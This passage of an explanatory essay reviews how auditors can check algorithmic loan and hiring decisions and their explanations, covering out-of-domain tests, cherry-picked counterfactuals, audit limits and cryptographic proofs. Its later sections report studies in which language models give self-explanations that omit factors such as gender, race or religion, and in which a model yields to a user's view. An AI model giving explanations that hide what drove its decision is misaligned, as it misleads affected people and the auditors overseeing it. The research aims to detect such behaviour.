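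In a later exchange, critics proposed measures that rely on further assumptions about how the data arose. King and Zeng (2009), in *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, accept that their own measures may be too conservative if those assumptions hold, but say researchers usually can't be certain they do.

Auditors who alter cases want to know how the model would score the altered records. When the journalists made everyone in Rotterdam's data a migrant mother, the model's output gave them exactly that. A test like King and Zeng's instead shows whether the training data gave the model any basis for the score. It could also have separated the plausible altered records from the implausible ones, though with 315 features the auditor would need to measure each record's distance from the training data instead of checking whether it falls inside the convex hull.

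Advice for applicants can also fall outside the range of the data. Under the lender's formula, Ana would be approved with up to four missed payments if she earned 70,000 euros, but nobody in the data who earned more than 45,000 euros had missed any payments.

An auditor can also measure model dependence directly by training several models on different parts of the data and comparing their answers. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025), a review of models that simulate atoms, describes research in which a density measure closely matched how much such models disagreed. Both measures also tracked the models' errors.

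### Whether flagged predictions are less accurate

Sahigara and colleagues compared the tests on a model that predicts how strongly chemicals build up in living organisms. The model used five descriptors and was trained on 378 chemicals. They tried it on 95 chemicals from the same dataset and 108 from another source. The table shows how many chemicals each test flagged and how much larger the typical error was for flagged chemicals than for the rest. Errors are on a logarithmic scale, and the model's typical error for the 95 chemicals was 0.60.

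| Test | Flagged, of 95 | Extra error if flagged | Flagged, of 108 | Extra error if flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 0 | – | 2 | 1.80 |
| Distance from the average (equivalent to leverage) | 6 | −0.17 | 5 | 0.16 |
| Distance to five nearest cases | 7 | 0.03 | 11 | 0.94 |
| Convex hull | 22 | −0.05 | 31 | 0.37 |
| Density | 29 | 0.16 | 46 | 0.37 |

For chemicals from the same dataset, flags were of little use for identifying larger errors. The model predicted chemicals outside the hull slightly better than those inside. For chemicals from the other source, every test flagged a group with larger errors. The range check flagged only two chemicals, but they had the largest errors, while the density test flagged 43% of the chemicals. Distance to the nearest cases gave perhaps the best balance between the size of the errors and the number of chemicals flagged, at least on this model.

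Newer studies mostly find larger errors outside the domain:

- *ERβ-Score* (2026) predicts which compounds act on an estrogen receptor. For 316 compounds close to the training data, the model had an 87% chance of ranking a randomly chosen active compound above an inactive one. For the 23 compounds outside the domain this fell to 41%, where guessing would give 50%.
- In *Developing predictive models for µ opioid receptor binding* (2025), every model had a higher overall accuracy inside a domain based on feature ranges than outside it.
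- *Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening* (2026) reports that both the predictions and the models' own estimates of their uncertainty became less reliable as density fell. An auditor therefore cannot count on a model to report low confidence when it is out of its depth.

*Predicting Blood–Brain Barrier Permeability from Experimental Data* (2026) reports a typical error of 0.435 for 199 compounds inside the domain and 0.960 for 13 outside. This is one of the most striking results, but it is partly circular, because the study flagged nine of the 13 for their leverage and the other four for their unusually large errors. If it measured "unusually large" against the spread of all the test errors, those four account for at least about 70% of the squared error outside the domain, and the typical error of the other nine was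 at most about 0.63. That is still higher than the error inside the domain, but by much less. Nobody can flag a new compound by its error, because its true value is unknown.

A distance test can also miss a change in the data. *Decodable but Not Accessible* (2026) examines networks that analyse pictures of skin lesions. In all 13 saved versions of the networks, pictures from a different collection had a lower median distance from the training data than test pictures from the original collection, although they should have looked less familiar. An auditor who relied on that distance would have judged the new pictures safer. In one group of versions, the median was 8.57 for the new collection and 13.50 for the original.

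Models also differ in how sensitive they are to a shortage of similar training cases. *A Hybrid Gaussian Process-Extreme Gradient Boosting Machine Learning Framework* (2026) found such a difference between two models that predict the strength of thin domes. Good results on familiar cases do not show which model is more robust. *BOOM* (2025), a benchmark for predicting the properties of molecules, found that models with low scores on familiar molecules also scored poorly on unfamiliar ones, but that high scores on familiar molecules did not guarantee high scores on unfamiliar ones.

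A provider should therefore test its limit on cases with known outcomes. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (2026) describes how environmental scientists do this. They hold back parts of the training data in turn, test the model on them, and record how different the held-back cases are from the rest. They then accept predictions only for places that differ from the training data no more than the held-back cases did. Within this area, the measured accuracy was closer to the map's true accuracy.

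### What an auditor should do with a flag

A flag means the training data give little support for a prediction, not that the prediction is wrong. The applicant at (80, 4) may well repay, and a refusal would have no more support in the data than the approval did. The useful response is to get other evidence, for instance by having a loan officer look into why someone with a high income missed four payments.

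Refusing everyone who is flagged would be a poor rule because it would most affect groups that are rare in the data, such as people under 27 in the Rotterdam data. It would also keep those groups rare in the lender's repayment records.

People who are approved have no reason to complain, so auditors also have to look for flagged approvals themselves. They can run the tests on all recent decisions and check whether the provider treats flagged cases differently.

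Finally, the auditor should ask which training cases the provider counted. Ana passed all five tests largely because A and C are close to her, but the lender refused both and could observe repayment only for B, D and G. If the lender counts only those three, whose lowest income is 38,000 euros, Ana fails even the range check.

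## Checking explanations that the provider has chosen

Whether Ana passes a range check depends on which training cases the lender counts. The lender has even more freedom when it chooses a counterfactual to send her, because many changes to an application can reverse a decision, and which of them counts as the smallest depends on how distance is measured. The lender can therefore choose a counterfactual that leaves out a feature it would rather not mention, without saying anything false.

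Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, give the example of Bob, a fictional lender who refuses a loan to Alice. He tells her that she would have got it if she had earned 10,000 euros more and worked two more years. This is true, but she would also have got the loan if she had been a man. Bob had said that he prefers explanations that change few features, so by his own rule he should have told her about gender.

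### What counts as cherry-picking

The definition starts from the set of admissible explanations, which contains every counterfactual that the provider's models and methods could produce for this person. A utility function gives each one a score, such as

u(x, e) = −(number of features on which e differs from x),

where x is the person's record and e is the altered one. The provider ranks the explanations by this score and breaks ties by a fixed rule. Reporting any explanation other than the top-ranked one is cherry-picking.

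In another example from the paper, a lender refuses a 30-year-old woman who earns 25,000 euros and has a temporary contract. The table shows five changes that would get her approved. The lender computes the distance by dividing each change in income or age by that feature's range in the example, and counting a change of gender or contract as 1.

| Option | Income (euros) | Gender | Contract | Age | Features changed | Distance |
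|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28,000 | male | temporary | 30 | 2 | 1.04 |
| 2 | 30,000 | female | permanent | 35 | 3 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 26,000 | female | permanent | 31 | 3 | 1.02 |
| 4 | 35,000 | male | temporary | 32 | 3 | 1.47 |
| 5 | 30,000 | male | permanent | 35 | 4 | 1.80 |

If the lender's rule is to change as few features as possible, it must report option 1, which reveals that gender matters. Reporting option 3 would be cherry-picking. But the lender could look at the list first and then announce that its rule is to report the closest option. Option 3 would then comply with the rule, and an auditor who knew only the announced rule would find nothing wrong. Hinns and colleagues call this kind of concealment "omittance". It is hard to challenge because closeness is a respectable rule.

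### Alice audits Bob

The same paper then makes Alice an auditor and uses experiments on Adult, a public dataset about people's incomes, to test what she could find out. Bob's model is a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote. He generates counterfactuals with a version of DiCE that replaces one randomly chosen feature with a value from the training data, then tries two features, and so on until the decision changes. Running it with ten seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices, gives him ten candidate explanations for each person. Bob secretly avoids any candidate that changes sex, relationship or marital status.

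Alice gets Bob's code, model, seeds and stated rule for the first ten people in the test data. If Bob says he reports the closest candidate, she can rerun the code and see that some of his explanations are farther away than others he could have given. Distances take many different values, so candidates rarely tie, and Bob usually has to accept a measurably more distant candidate to avoid one that changes the person's sex.

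If Bob instead says that he reports the candidate with the fewest changes, Alice finds nothing wrong in those ten cases. The number of changes is a small whole number, so many candidates tie, and Bob can usually find one that leaves out the sensitive features and has just as few changes. When Alice checks the first 100 people, she finds eight for whom he reported more changes than necessary.

Ana's two counterfactuals, a higher income and a clean payment record, also tie because each changes one feature. If the provider promised to report the counterfactual with the shortest scaled distance, it would have to report the higher income.

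Alice's result also shows how large a sample an auditor needs. If 8% of cases expose the selection, a random sample of ten will include none of them about 43% of the time (0.92¹⁰). She would need 36 cases for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Finding none would still not clear Bob, because he could have tried other seeds, methods or rules and left them out of the procedure he disclosed. A single better explanation is enough to prove that he departed from his stated rule, but to rule out a departure she would have to compare every candidate, including any he never mentioned.

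### When the auditor knows less

Auditors often get the code without the seeds, or a description of the method without the model. Hinns and colleagues tested whether cherry-picking could still be detected in such cases by running DiCE with 50 seeds for the model and another 50 for the counterfactual search. They used each seed twice, once with all features allowed to change and once with the sensitive features held fixed, for 200 runs in total. Each run explained decisions about the same 500 people.

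They then paired the runs by seed, and in 25 of the 100 pairs the run that avoided sensitive features needed fewer changes on average than the unrestricted one. An auditor who expected cherry-picked explanations to score worse would have cleared the provider in those cases. The restricted runs sometimes did better because this version of DiCE stops at its first success, so excluding some features can lead it to a better answer by luck. Changing the search seed affected the results more than changing the model's seed did, and switching to a different version of DiCE affected them most.

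These figures come from one dataset and a fairly crude search. A method that reliably found the best counterfactual would leave less random variation to conceal a provider's selection of explanations, though the provider could still choose among methods.

An auditor who sees only the explanations can almost never detect selection, because any explanation could be the best one under some model and some rule. One exception is when the provider has committed to a simple type of model. Suppose a lender says it uses a linear score, in which each extra euro of income always counts in the same direction. If it tells women that they would have been approved with a higher income and men that they would have been approved with a lower one, no linear score could have produced both explanations. Customers could discover this by comparing their letters, without the lender's help.

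### How many people would have to compare notes

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculate the limits of such comparisons. Their auditor, who might be a regulator or a group of customers, receives a random sample of people with the model's decision and the provider's explanation for each, but cannot submit cases of her own choosing.

Each explanation consists of a region around the person and a simple rule for everyone in it. The small lender might tell Ana that it refuses everyone who earns less than 38,000 euros and has missed at least one payment. Consistency means that the rule matches the model's actual decisions. For a region R, a simple rule g and a model f, the auditor wants to know

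P(g(x′) ≠ f(x′) | x′ is in R),

which is the share of people in the region for whom the rule gives the wrong answer. She sets a tolerance, such as 5%, and estimates how many of the provider's explanations exceed it.

To do this, she needs other people in the region. Locality, written λ, is the share of the population in the smallest region that the provider uses. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the sample an auditor needs grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ. With much less data, any auditing method will, for some combination of model and explanations, give an inaccurate estimate at least a third of the time. They also describe a method that uses half of the sample to test the explanations given to the other half, and it succeeds with a sample size roughly proportional to 1/λ.

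This becomes a problem when there are many features. Suppose an explanation covers everyone who resembles Ana in every feature, half of all applicants resemble her in any one feature, and the features are independent. With d features, λ is then (1/2)ᵈ.

| Features | Share of applicants in the region | Applicants needed to expect 100 in the region |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 400 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 3,200 |
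| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 102,400 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | about 105 million |

Real features overlap, which puts more people in each region, but half of every feature's range is also a generous size for a region. In an example from the paper, the data lie on three nested spheres, and the model puts the middle sphere in a different class from the other two. For a point on the outer sphere, any explanation that draws a straight boundary inside a ball is either wrong for at least a sixth of the people it covers or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that limit is about one person in 1.2 billion.

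A claim that a counterfactual is the closest one is similar in form to the claims the theorem covers, although the theorem does not deal with counterfactuals directly. If an income of 40,000 euros is the smallest change that would get Ana a loan, then the lender must refuse everyone closer to her than that. The training cases include two such people, A and C, and the lender refused both. With 20 features, the training cases might include nobody that close to her.

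Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users can never audit explanations, and that an auditor needs more access to the model. That is too strong for a model with few features, and they accept that some explanations of simple tabular data can be audited. The shortage is also of real people, so an auditor who can submit her own cases can fill Ana's region with invented applicants.

Even passing the consistency test would not clear Bob, because his explanation to Alice was true of his model and the problem was what he left out.

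### When the auditor can trust the explanations

Honest explanations can make an audit much shorter. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies an auditor who wants to know whether a model is sensitive to one feature, meaning that changing only that feature changes the decision for some people. The auditor chooses which cases to submit, and the provider returns a truthful decision and explanation for each.

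Without explanations, she can submit random pairs of cases that differ only in that feature. If the feature changes the decision in 1% of pairs, she needs about 300 pairs for a 95% chance of finding such a pair. But if the model is linear and the provider returns the closest counterfactual by straight-line distance, one query is enough. The shortest path from a point to a straight boundary meets it at a right angle, so the closest counterfactual changes each feature in proportion to its weight in the model and leaves a feature with no weight unchanged.

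For Ana, the closest point on the boundary in raw units has an income of about 34.06 and 0.41 missed payments. Its income is 0.059 higher than hers and its missed payments are 0.59 lower. The second change is ten times the first, so the auditor learns from this one counterfactual that a missed payment counts ten times as much as 1,000 euros of income.

No lender would send Ana that answer, because nobody can have 0.41 missed payments. Lenders would instead send explanations that change as few features as possible, and the method fails on these. If the lender reported an income of 40 and no other change, the auditor would conclude that missed payments have no effect. Bob's explanation to Alice changed her income and years of work but not her gender, so an auditor using the same test would conclude that his model ignores gender.

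The paper's experiments used other kinds of explanation, including anchors. An anchor is a region around a case in which the model nearly always makes the same decision. In the worst case, anchors don't reduce the number of queries the auditor needs. With typical anchors on the Adult data, however, the auditor estimated a linear model's weights more accurately than without them, using less than half as many queries.

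For decision trees, the explanation is the path of questions that led to the decision. The auditor checks whether the feature appears in the path. If it doesn't, she alters the case to send it down another branch. The table gives the average number of queries over 1,000 runs, for trees up to 15 questions deep.

| Data | Feature tested | Questions and end points in the tree | Queries with explanations | Queries with random pairs |
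|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | gender | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Credit default | sex | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |
| Forest cover | type of wilderness area | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |

These results do not contradict the theorem about locality. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg ask how much evidence an auditor needs to test the explanations, whereas Yadav and colleagues ask how much she can learn about the model by relying on them. The XAudit auditor also chooses her own queries and knows what type of model she is auditing.

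If the provider may be lying, explanations may no longer save the auditor any work. To check an anchor, she has to sample cases inside it and see how often the decision is the same. Measuring this to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 samples, by a standard statistical bound. That is far more than the 300 pairs she would need to look for a 1% effect without explanations, so Yadav and colleagues advise a distrustful auditor to ignore anchors and test the feature directly.

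### Letting the auditor compute the explanation

The simplest remedy is for the auditor to generate the counterfactuals herself. If she can find the one Bob left out, she doesn't have to prove that he chose his explanation selectively. With query access, she can resubmit Alice's application with only the gender changed. If it is approved, that one query shows that gender affected the decision. But for Option 1 in the earlier table, which changes both gender and income, changing gender alone might not be enough.

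She also needs honest answers to her queries, because a company that knows it is being audited can treat the auditor differently from its customers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report about Meta's public library of advertisements. According to the report, Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scam ads, then ran the same searches and deleted the ads the regulators would have found.

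Faking a good result can take very few false answers. Suppose that an auditor compares approval rates for two groups. To hide part of the gap between them, the provider must falsify at least

(size of the part to hide) × (number of people in the smaller group)

answers. With 200 people in each group, hiding one percentage point takes two false answers out of 400.

The auditor can include some records whose true results she already knows, perhaps because she submitted them earlier as an ordinary customer. If the provider falsifies m of n answers and cannot recognise these k test records, her chance of catching it is

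1 − (1 − m/n)ᵏ.

If 2 of the provider's 400 answers are false, 20 randomly chosen test records have only about a 10% chance of including at least one of them. If the provider had to falsify 40 answers, the chance would be 88%.

Godinot and colleagues hide from the provider which decisions the auditor is checking. The provider first has to record decisions for a much larger set of cases than the auditor needs. The auditor then retrieves the ones she wants through an encrypted request that does not reveal her selection to the provider. To hide the same gap, the provider must now falsify more answers, spread across the whole set. The method protects decisions rather than explanations, but an auditor could use it to check counterfactuals by mixing altered copies of Ana's application with thousands of other records.

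Access to the model's internal values also helps expose false answers. Goyal and colleagues gave their simulated auditor access to three layers of each network, one after another, starting nearest the output. The first and last layers improved detection, but the middle one added almost nothing to the information already available.

### Fixing the method in advance

If providers continue to write the explanations, regulators can limit their choices beforehand. Hinns and colleagues recommend that providers disclose every setting and seed, and state the length of the search as a number of steps, because a time limit gives different results on a faster computer. A regulator or an industry standard would set the seeds. They also want each high-stakes industry to agree on common methods and utility functions. For the small lender, a standard might specify the scaled distance and whole numbers of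 missed payments, so the lender would have to tell Ana about the income of 40,000 euros.

A rule is useful only if someone can check that the provider followed it. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, describe a way for a customer to do this without seeing the model:

1. The provider publishes a commitment, a string of characters that ties it to one set of internal numbers for the model without revealing them.
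2. The provider commits to a secret random number in the same way, and the customer supplies another. The software uses their sum as the seed, so the provider can't keep trying seeds until it likes the result.
3. The provider returns the decision, the explanation and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is correct without disclosing the private numbers in it.
4. The customer's software checks the proof.

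The researchers used LIME, a method that explains a decision by fitting a simple weighted sum to the model's outputs on invented cases similar to the real one. Generating a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes, and checking it took about 0.12 seconds. In another version, the software first searched in several directions for a nearby case with the other decision, much like a counterfactual search. Proofs for that version took almost five minutes. The models were tiny, with two layers of 16 units or about five decision trees, so proofs for a bank's model could take much longer.

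A valid proof shows that the provider followed the agreed method on the model it committed to, but not that the model is fair. Researchers have made models produce misleading explanations. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) conclude in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that no explanation computed after the decision can certify that a model's reasoning is fair.

### Making the explanation something an auditor can test

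A counterfactual on its own describes only a single point. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, want providers to also state the conditions under which it holds. In their example, based on German credit data, a refused applicant learns from the card that she should save 100 Deutschmarks. She also learns that this advice holds for any larger amount as long as she does not open a checking account, and that her housing does not affect it but a change of job might.

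A counterfactual provably gives no reliable information about a model's behaviour unless it holds throughout some region, either around the altered case or around the original one. By this standard, the smallest change that reverses a decision is a poor explanation, because it puts the altered case right on the decision boundary. The lender could suggest an income of 41,000 euros to Ana rather than exactly 40,000, and add that it approves anyone who earns at least 40,000 and has missed no more than one payment.

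An auditor with query access can test that statement on invented applicants. A card also makes omissions riskier for the provider. If Bob had to list the features that do not affect Alice's result, he would either leave gender off the list or make a false statement that one query could expose.

The table shows which claims an auditor can check with each kind of access.

| The auditor has | What she can check |
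|---|---|
| Explanations and decisions only | Whether they contradict one another, or the type of model the provider says it uses |
| Query access | Whether a counterfactual is valid, and whether there is a better one that the provider did not report |
| Model access and the full procedure | Whether the procedure really returns the reported explanation |
| Data access as well | Whether the neighbours and prototypes are the ones the stated method would select |

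Providers resist the last two because they regard their models as trade secrets, though a court or data protection authority can examine the material without publishing it. An auditor sometimes also needs the training cases as well as the model to repeat a counterfactual search, as with DiCE and NICE, which both copy values from those cases.

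## Language models asked to explain their own decisions

Large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, seem to make explanations easy to get. A lender could paste Ana's application into one, ask for a decision, and then ask what would have changed it. The reply might be that an income of 37,000 euros would have led to approval.

A counterfactual search submits altered applications to the model and checks the decisions. A language model asked for a counterfactual writes it word by word, like any other text, without first making a decision on the altered application. Its reply is a prediction of what the model would do, and it can be wrong even though it looks like any other counterfactual.

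To test the prediction, an auditor has to submit the altered application in a new session. In the old session, the model's input still includes its earlier decision and explanation, and either could influence the result.

### Three tasks small enough to check completely

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested seven models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. The models judged whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, and whether a patient had heart disease.

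Each case had only two to four features, so the researchers could ask for a decision on every possible combination. The income task, for example, had 80 ages and 24 levels of education, which makes 1,920 people. With all the decisions in hand, they could look up the true smallest change for any case and compare it with the one the model gave. They measured

excess distance = d(x, x′) − d(x, x*),

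where x is the original case, x′ is the model's counterfactual and x* is the nearest case that received the other decision. The distance d runs from 0 to 1, the full span of the data.

The models were first asked only for a change that would reverse the decision. Nearly all their answers were valid, but they changed far more than necessary. When o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one worth more than $1.5 million, it gave the largest house in the data 46% of the time, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet.

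For Ana, the equivalent would be hearing that she would have got the loan with an income of 90,000 euros and no missed payments. If we divide each change by the feature's range and take the average, that answer is 0.50 away from her, while an income of 40,000 euros is only 0.04 away. The excess of 0.46 is about as large as o3's average for houses and heart disease.

When the researchers then asked for the smallest change and explained how they would measure it, the models made changes that were too small. On the income task, average validity across the seven models fell from 97% to 36%. The table shows o3's results.

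| | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Asked for any change** | | | |
| Valid answers | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average excess distance | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Exactly the smallest change | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| **Asked for the smallest change** | | | |
| Valid answers | about 40% | about 40% | about 40% |
| Average excess distance, valid answers only | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Exactly the smallest change | 26% | 24% | 18% |

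The low excess distances in the second half are less impressive than they look, because a tiny change reverses the decision only if the case was already close to the boundary, and the average leaves out every case where the change failed to reverse it. No model found the exact smallest change more than 32% of the time on any task.

### Why the answers failed

A change may fail to alter a language model's decision because the model's decision boundary isn't fixed. The model can decide the same case differently if the wording changes, or because the software picks words partly at random, so a change that fails in one session might have worked in another.

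To check whether an unstable decision boundary explained the failures, the researchers used o3 to write 50 versions of the income question and gave them all to Meta's Llama 3.3, with a setting that makes its answers more variable. The model's decisions varied only in a narrow band around the boundary. Of the counterfactuals that had originally failed, 91.4% failed under all 50 versions, so for this model and task, an unstable boundary could explain at most about 9% of the failures.

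Poor arithmetic was not the main problem either. When given four houses and asked which was closest to a fifth, o3 was right every time, so arithmetic cannot account for its results. It may have held back the models that do not write out their reasoning before answering, which were right 58% to 72% of the time.

The researchers found a more likely cause in the reasoning that one DeepSeek model wrote before its answers. In 30 samples, the model compared possible changes correctly but never tried to predict its own decision on the altered house. It often wrote as if another model were making the decisions. Explicit instructions to predict its own decisions raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%. The researchers suggest that ordinary training does not reward a model for predicting what it would do in a separate session.

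### Larger models and easier edits

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) has since reported better results. Newer models don't explain the improvement, because the ten models tested belong to the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, which date from 2024. Each model classified a text, edited it as little as possible to try to reverse its answer, and then classified the edited version. The tasks were to judge whether film reviews were positive and whether one statement followed from another. The table shows how often the edit reversed the answer.

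| Model and number of adjustable values | Film reviews | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion | 3% | 22% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 82% | 87% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 17% | 53% |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 94% | 94% |

Each doubling in size added about 12 percentage points. This suggests that today's much stronger models may also do better on tasks like Ana's, but the study does not show this because it measured small changes differently, by how much of the text stayed the same. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" changes only a few letters but turns a bad review into a good one, well past the boundary. In a table of numbers, that would count as a large excess distance.

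Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the models to list the words behind their answer before editing those words. The edits were then usually closer to the words that people had marked as important, but they did not reliably reverse more answers. For the largest Qwen model, the share of edits that reversed its answer on film reviews fell from 94% to 83%. An explanation can therefore become more convincing to a human reader while becoming a worse guide to the model. Reliability also varies by task, as *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) found with an earlier generation of models.

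### Explanations that help people predict

The evidence is more favourable if the explanation only has to help someone guess the model's other decisions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this with 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A model judged a case, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. A second model then predicted how the first would judge a similar patient from the same data, who differed in at most two features. It made one prediction without the explanation and one with it. The researchers calculated

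gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the explanation raised accuracy from 80% to 86%, for example, it would remove 6 of every 20 errors, a gain of 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%, and each of the 18 models' explanations helped on average.

Most of that benefit did not depend on the model having special access to its own workings. When the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different company's model that had given the same answer, the gain fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points (from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family). The researchers regard this small difference as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves.

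After 5% to 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, all five predicting models predicted wrongly. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to either let a car drive on and kill four men or make it swerve and kill four women. It let the car drive on and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

The two Mayne studies measure different things, so their results are compatible. If a model's explanation is that missed payments count heavily against applicants, an auditor can use it to guess how the model will treat B or H, but Ana can't work out from it that she needs 40,000 euros. The later study also sorted numbers into bands, such as ages 40 to 50, so a model never had to place a boundary exactly. The two studies had no models in common, so they can't show whether newer models have become better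 at finding the smallest change.

### Training models to give better explanations

Developers can reward a model for explanations that make it predictable. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026), the training works roughly as follows:

1. Add a hint to a question, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours one answer.
2. Run the model with and without the hint, and keep the reasoning it writes in the first case.
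3. Give that reasoning to a second model, which predicts the answer without the hint.
4. If the prediction is wrong, have the first model rewrite its reasoning to state truthfully whether the hint mattered.
5. Train the model on the reasoning that led to correct predictions, and against the reasoning that did not.

A monitor read the reasoning of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on one set of logic questions to find answers that a hint had changed. It caught 12% of them before the model's additional training and 87% afterwards, with false alarms below 3%. In another test, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut and added that she thought it wasn't. The trained model still gave in to her, but it wrote that it would normally disagree and was adjusting its response to her view.

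The improvement was narrow. On more varied changes to the questions, predictions improved by only about 2 points, and on two of the four datasets this was because the model's answers had become more consistent, not because its reasoning was more informative. Training on hints did not help with these more varied changes. It also did little for hints against an answer, where the monitor's score rose from 53 to 57, while for hints in favour of an answer it rose from 34 to 72. An auditor should therefore ask which kinds of influence a provider trained its model to disclose, and test for other kinds.

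### Reasons for turning someone down

Employers now use language models to screen job applications, and the models can give a reason for each rejection, but that reason can be misleading. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) calls an explanation incomplete if it leaves out something that influenced the decision, and unsound if it cites something that didn't influence it.

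Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for incomplete explanations in seven models that decided whom to interview, using 1,336 pairs of résumés and job descriptions. They used another language model to read a few of the résumés and suggest factors that might affect the decisions, so they did not need a fixed list. The software then made two versions of each résumé, for example one with "he" and one with "she", and compared the decisions. It reported a factor only if its effect was statistically significant and the factor was cited in the model's reasoning in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

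Changes to names, pronouns and similar cues shifted the interview rate by about 3 to 5 percentage points. Five models favoured women and five favoured Black applicants, but they usually didn't give gender or race as a reason. In a similar test on loans, adding one sentence about an applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision, although the finances were identical. The model called the same level of debt a decisive problem in one version and acceptable in the other, and it didn't cite religion in either explanation.

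Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), however, found little or no bias in four models when they changed names associated with race, ethnicity and caste on résumés for 14 kinds of job (*Can AI Judge You?*). They could have missed a small effect because they used only 210 résumés, so a shift of 3 percentage points in yes-or-no decisions would amount to about six people. They also found that the models' decisions often failed to match the accompanying justifications.

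An auditor can check whether a stated reason is unsound by removing the supposed problem and asking again. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, did this with quiz questions, where the "candidates" were possible answers such as films, not job applicants. Each candidate came with a short profile. The model chose one, named another it had ruled out, and stated what was missing from the rejected candidate's profile, such as a date of death. Rastogi then added a sentence with the missing fact and repeated the question in a new session. The control was an irrelevant sentence of similar length.

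In the first of three parts of the largest run, with about 380 questions, the missing fact moved the model's choice to the edited option on 25 questions where the irrelevant sentence did not. The reverse happened on 7. This difference was statistically significant, but the differences in the other two parts were not. In the part with six options, the same irrelevant sentence moved the model's choice to the edited option more often when Rastogi added it to the option the model had named than when he added it to one the model had not mentioned.

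The stated reasons therefore had some connection with the choices, at least in one part, but the test doesn't show whether they caused the original decisions. A recruiter who ran the test on a rejected applicant would need the same control, because any edit to a close runner-up's résumé might change the result. Some reasons also fail a simpler check against the profile. In a pilot, about 32% of the specific complaints were about a fact that the profile actually contained.

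### Scoring every application twice

An employer can also test each decision directly, without asking for a reason. The Rotterdam journalists swapped one feature for a whole population to find its average effect. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026), the swap serves to find the individuals whose result it changes. The auditor first lists the protected traits, such as sex, race and age, and any features that closely stand in for them, called proxies. For each applicant x, the auditor makes a copy x₀ in which all of these have the values of an advantaged group and everything else stays the same. The shift is

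Δ = s(x) − s(x₀),

where s is the system's score. The audit flags the decision if one of the two scores reaches the pass mark and the other does not.

Suppose the small lender also took eight points off every woman's score, and that Ana and D are women. Ana would score 16 instead of 24, and D would score 27 instead of 35. The shift is −8 for both, but only D is flagged, because only she would have got the loan without the deduction. The flags alone would miss Ana's deduction, so an auditor should report the shifts as well.

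The audit needs only query access and takes two queries per person, or 20,000 for 10,000 applicants. A flag is also hard to dispute because it comes with two applications that differ only in the listed features and received different decisions. If the scores are genuine and repeatable, those features changed the result.

That guarantee covers only the features on the list. If the auditor leaves out postcode and the system uses it as a substitute for race, both copies have the same postcode and the audit finds nothing. In Barach's own results, much of the disparity remained after correction. He trained a simple model on the Adult income data as a stand-in for a hiring system, and it passed women at only 0.078 times the rate of men. Reversing every flagged decision raised this ratio to 0.449, still well below the 0.80 that US regulators use as a rule of thumb. The remaining gap came through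 features such as education and working hours, which differ between men and women. The audit cannot determine whether an employer is entitled to use those features.

The audit's results also depend on the choice of neutral values. The audit flagged 8.0% of the 14,653 test decisions. In only 0.9% of all decisions, or about 130, the person failed and their neutral copy passed. In the other 7.1%, the person passed and the copy failed. The model passed only 12.8% of people, so more than half of those it passed would have failed with the neutral values. An auditor should try other values before concluding that so many people owed their success to a protected trait.

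Barach also reports that reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest shifts would find 55% of the people who were harmed. But the auditor has already scored both copies, so reviewing only the flagged rejections, fewer than 1% of decisions, would find everyone who meets the audit's definition of harm.

The explanation that accompanies a flag is less reliable than the flag. One rejected person scored 28.1, and their neutral copy scored 66.3. The audit attributed 9.8 points of the difference to sex, 7.2 to age and 4.5 to race, a total of 21.5 out of about 38. The total falls short because the breakdown comes from a separate, simplified model of the scores. The auditor can find out what each trait contributed by neutralising the traits one at a time and in combination. For three traits, this takes eight queries instead of two.

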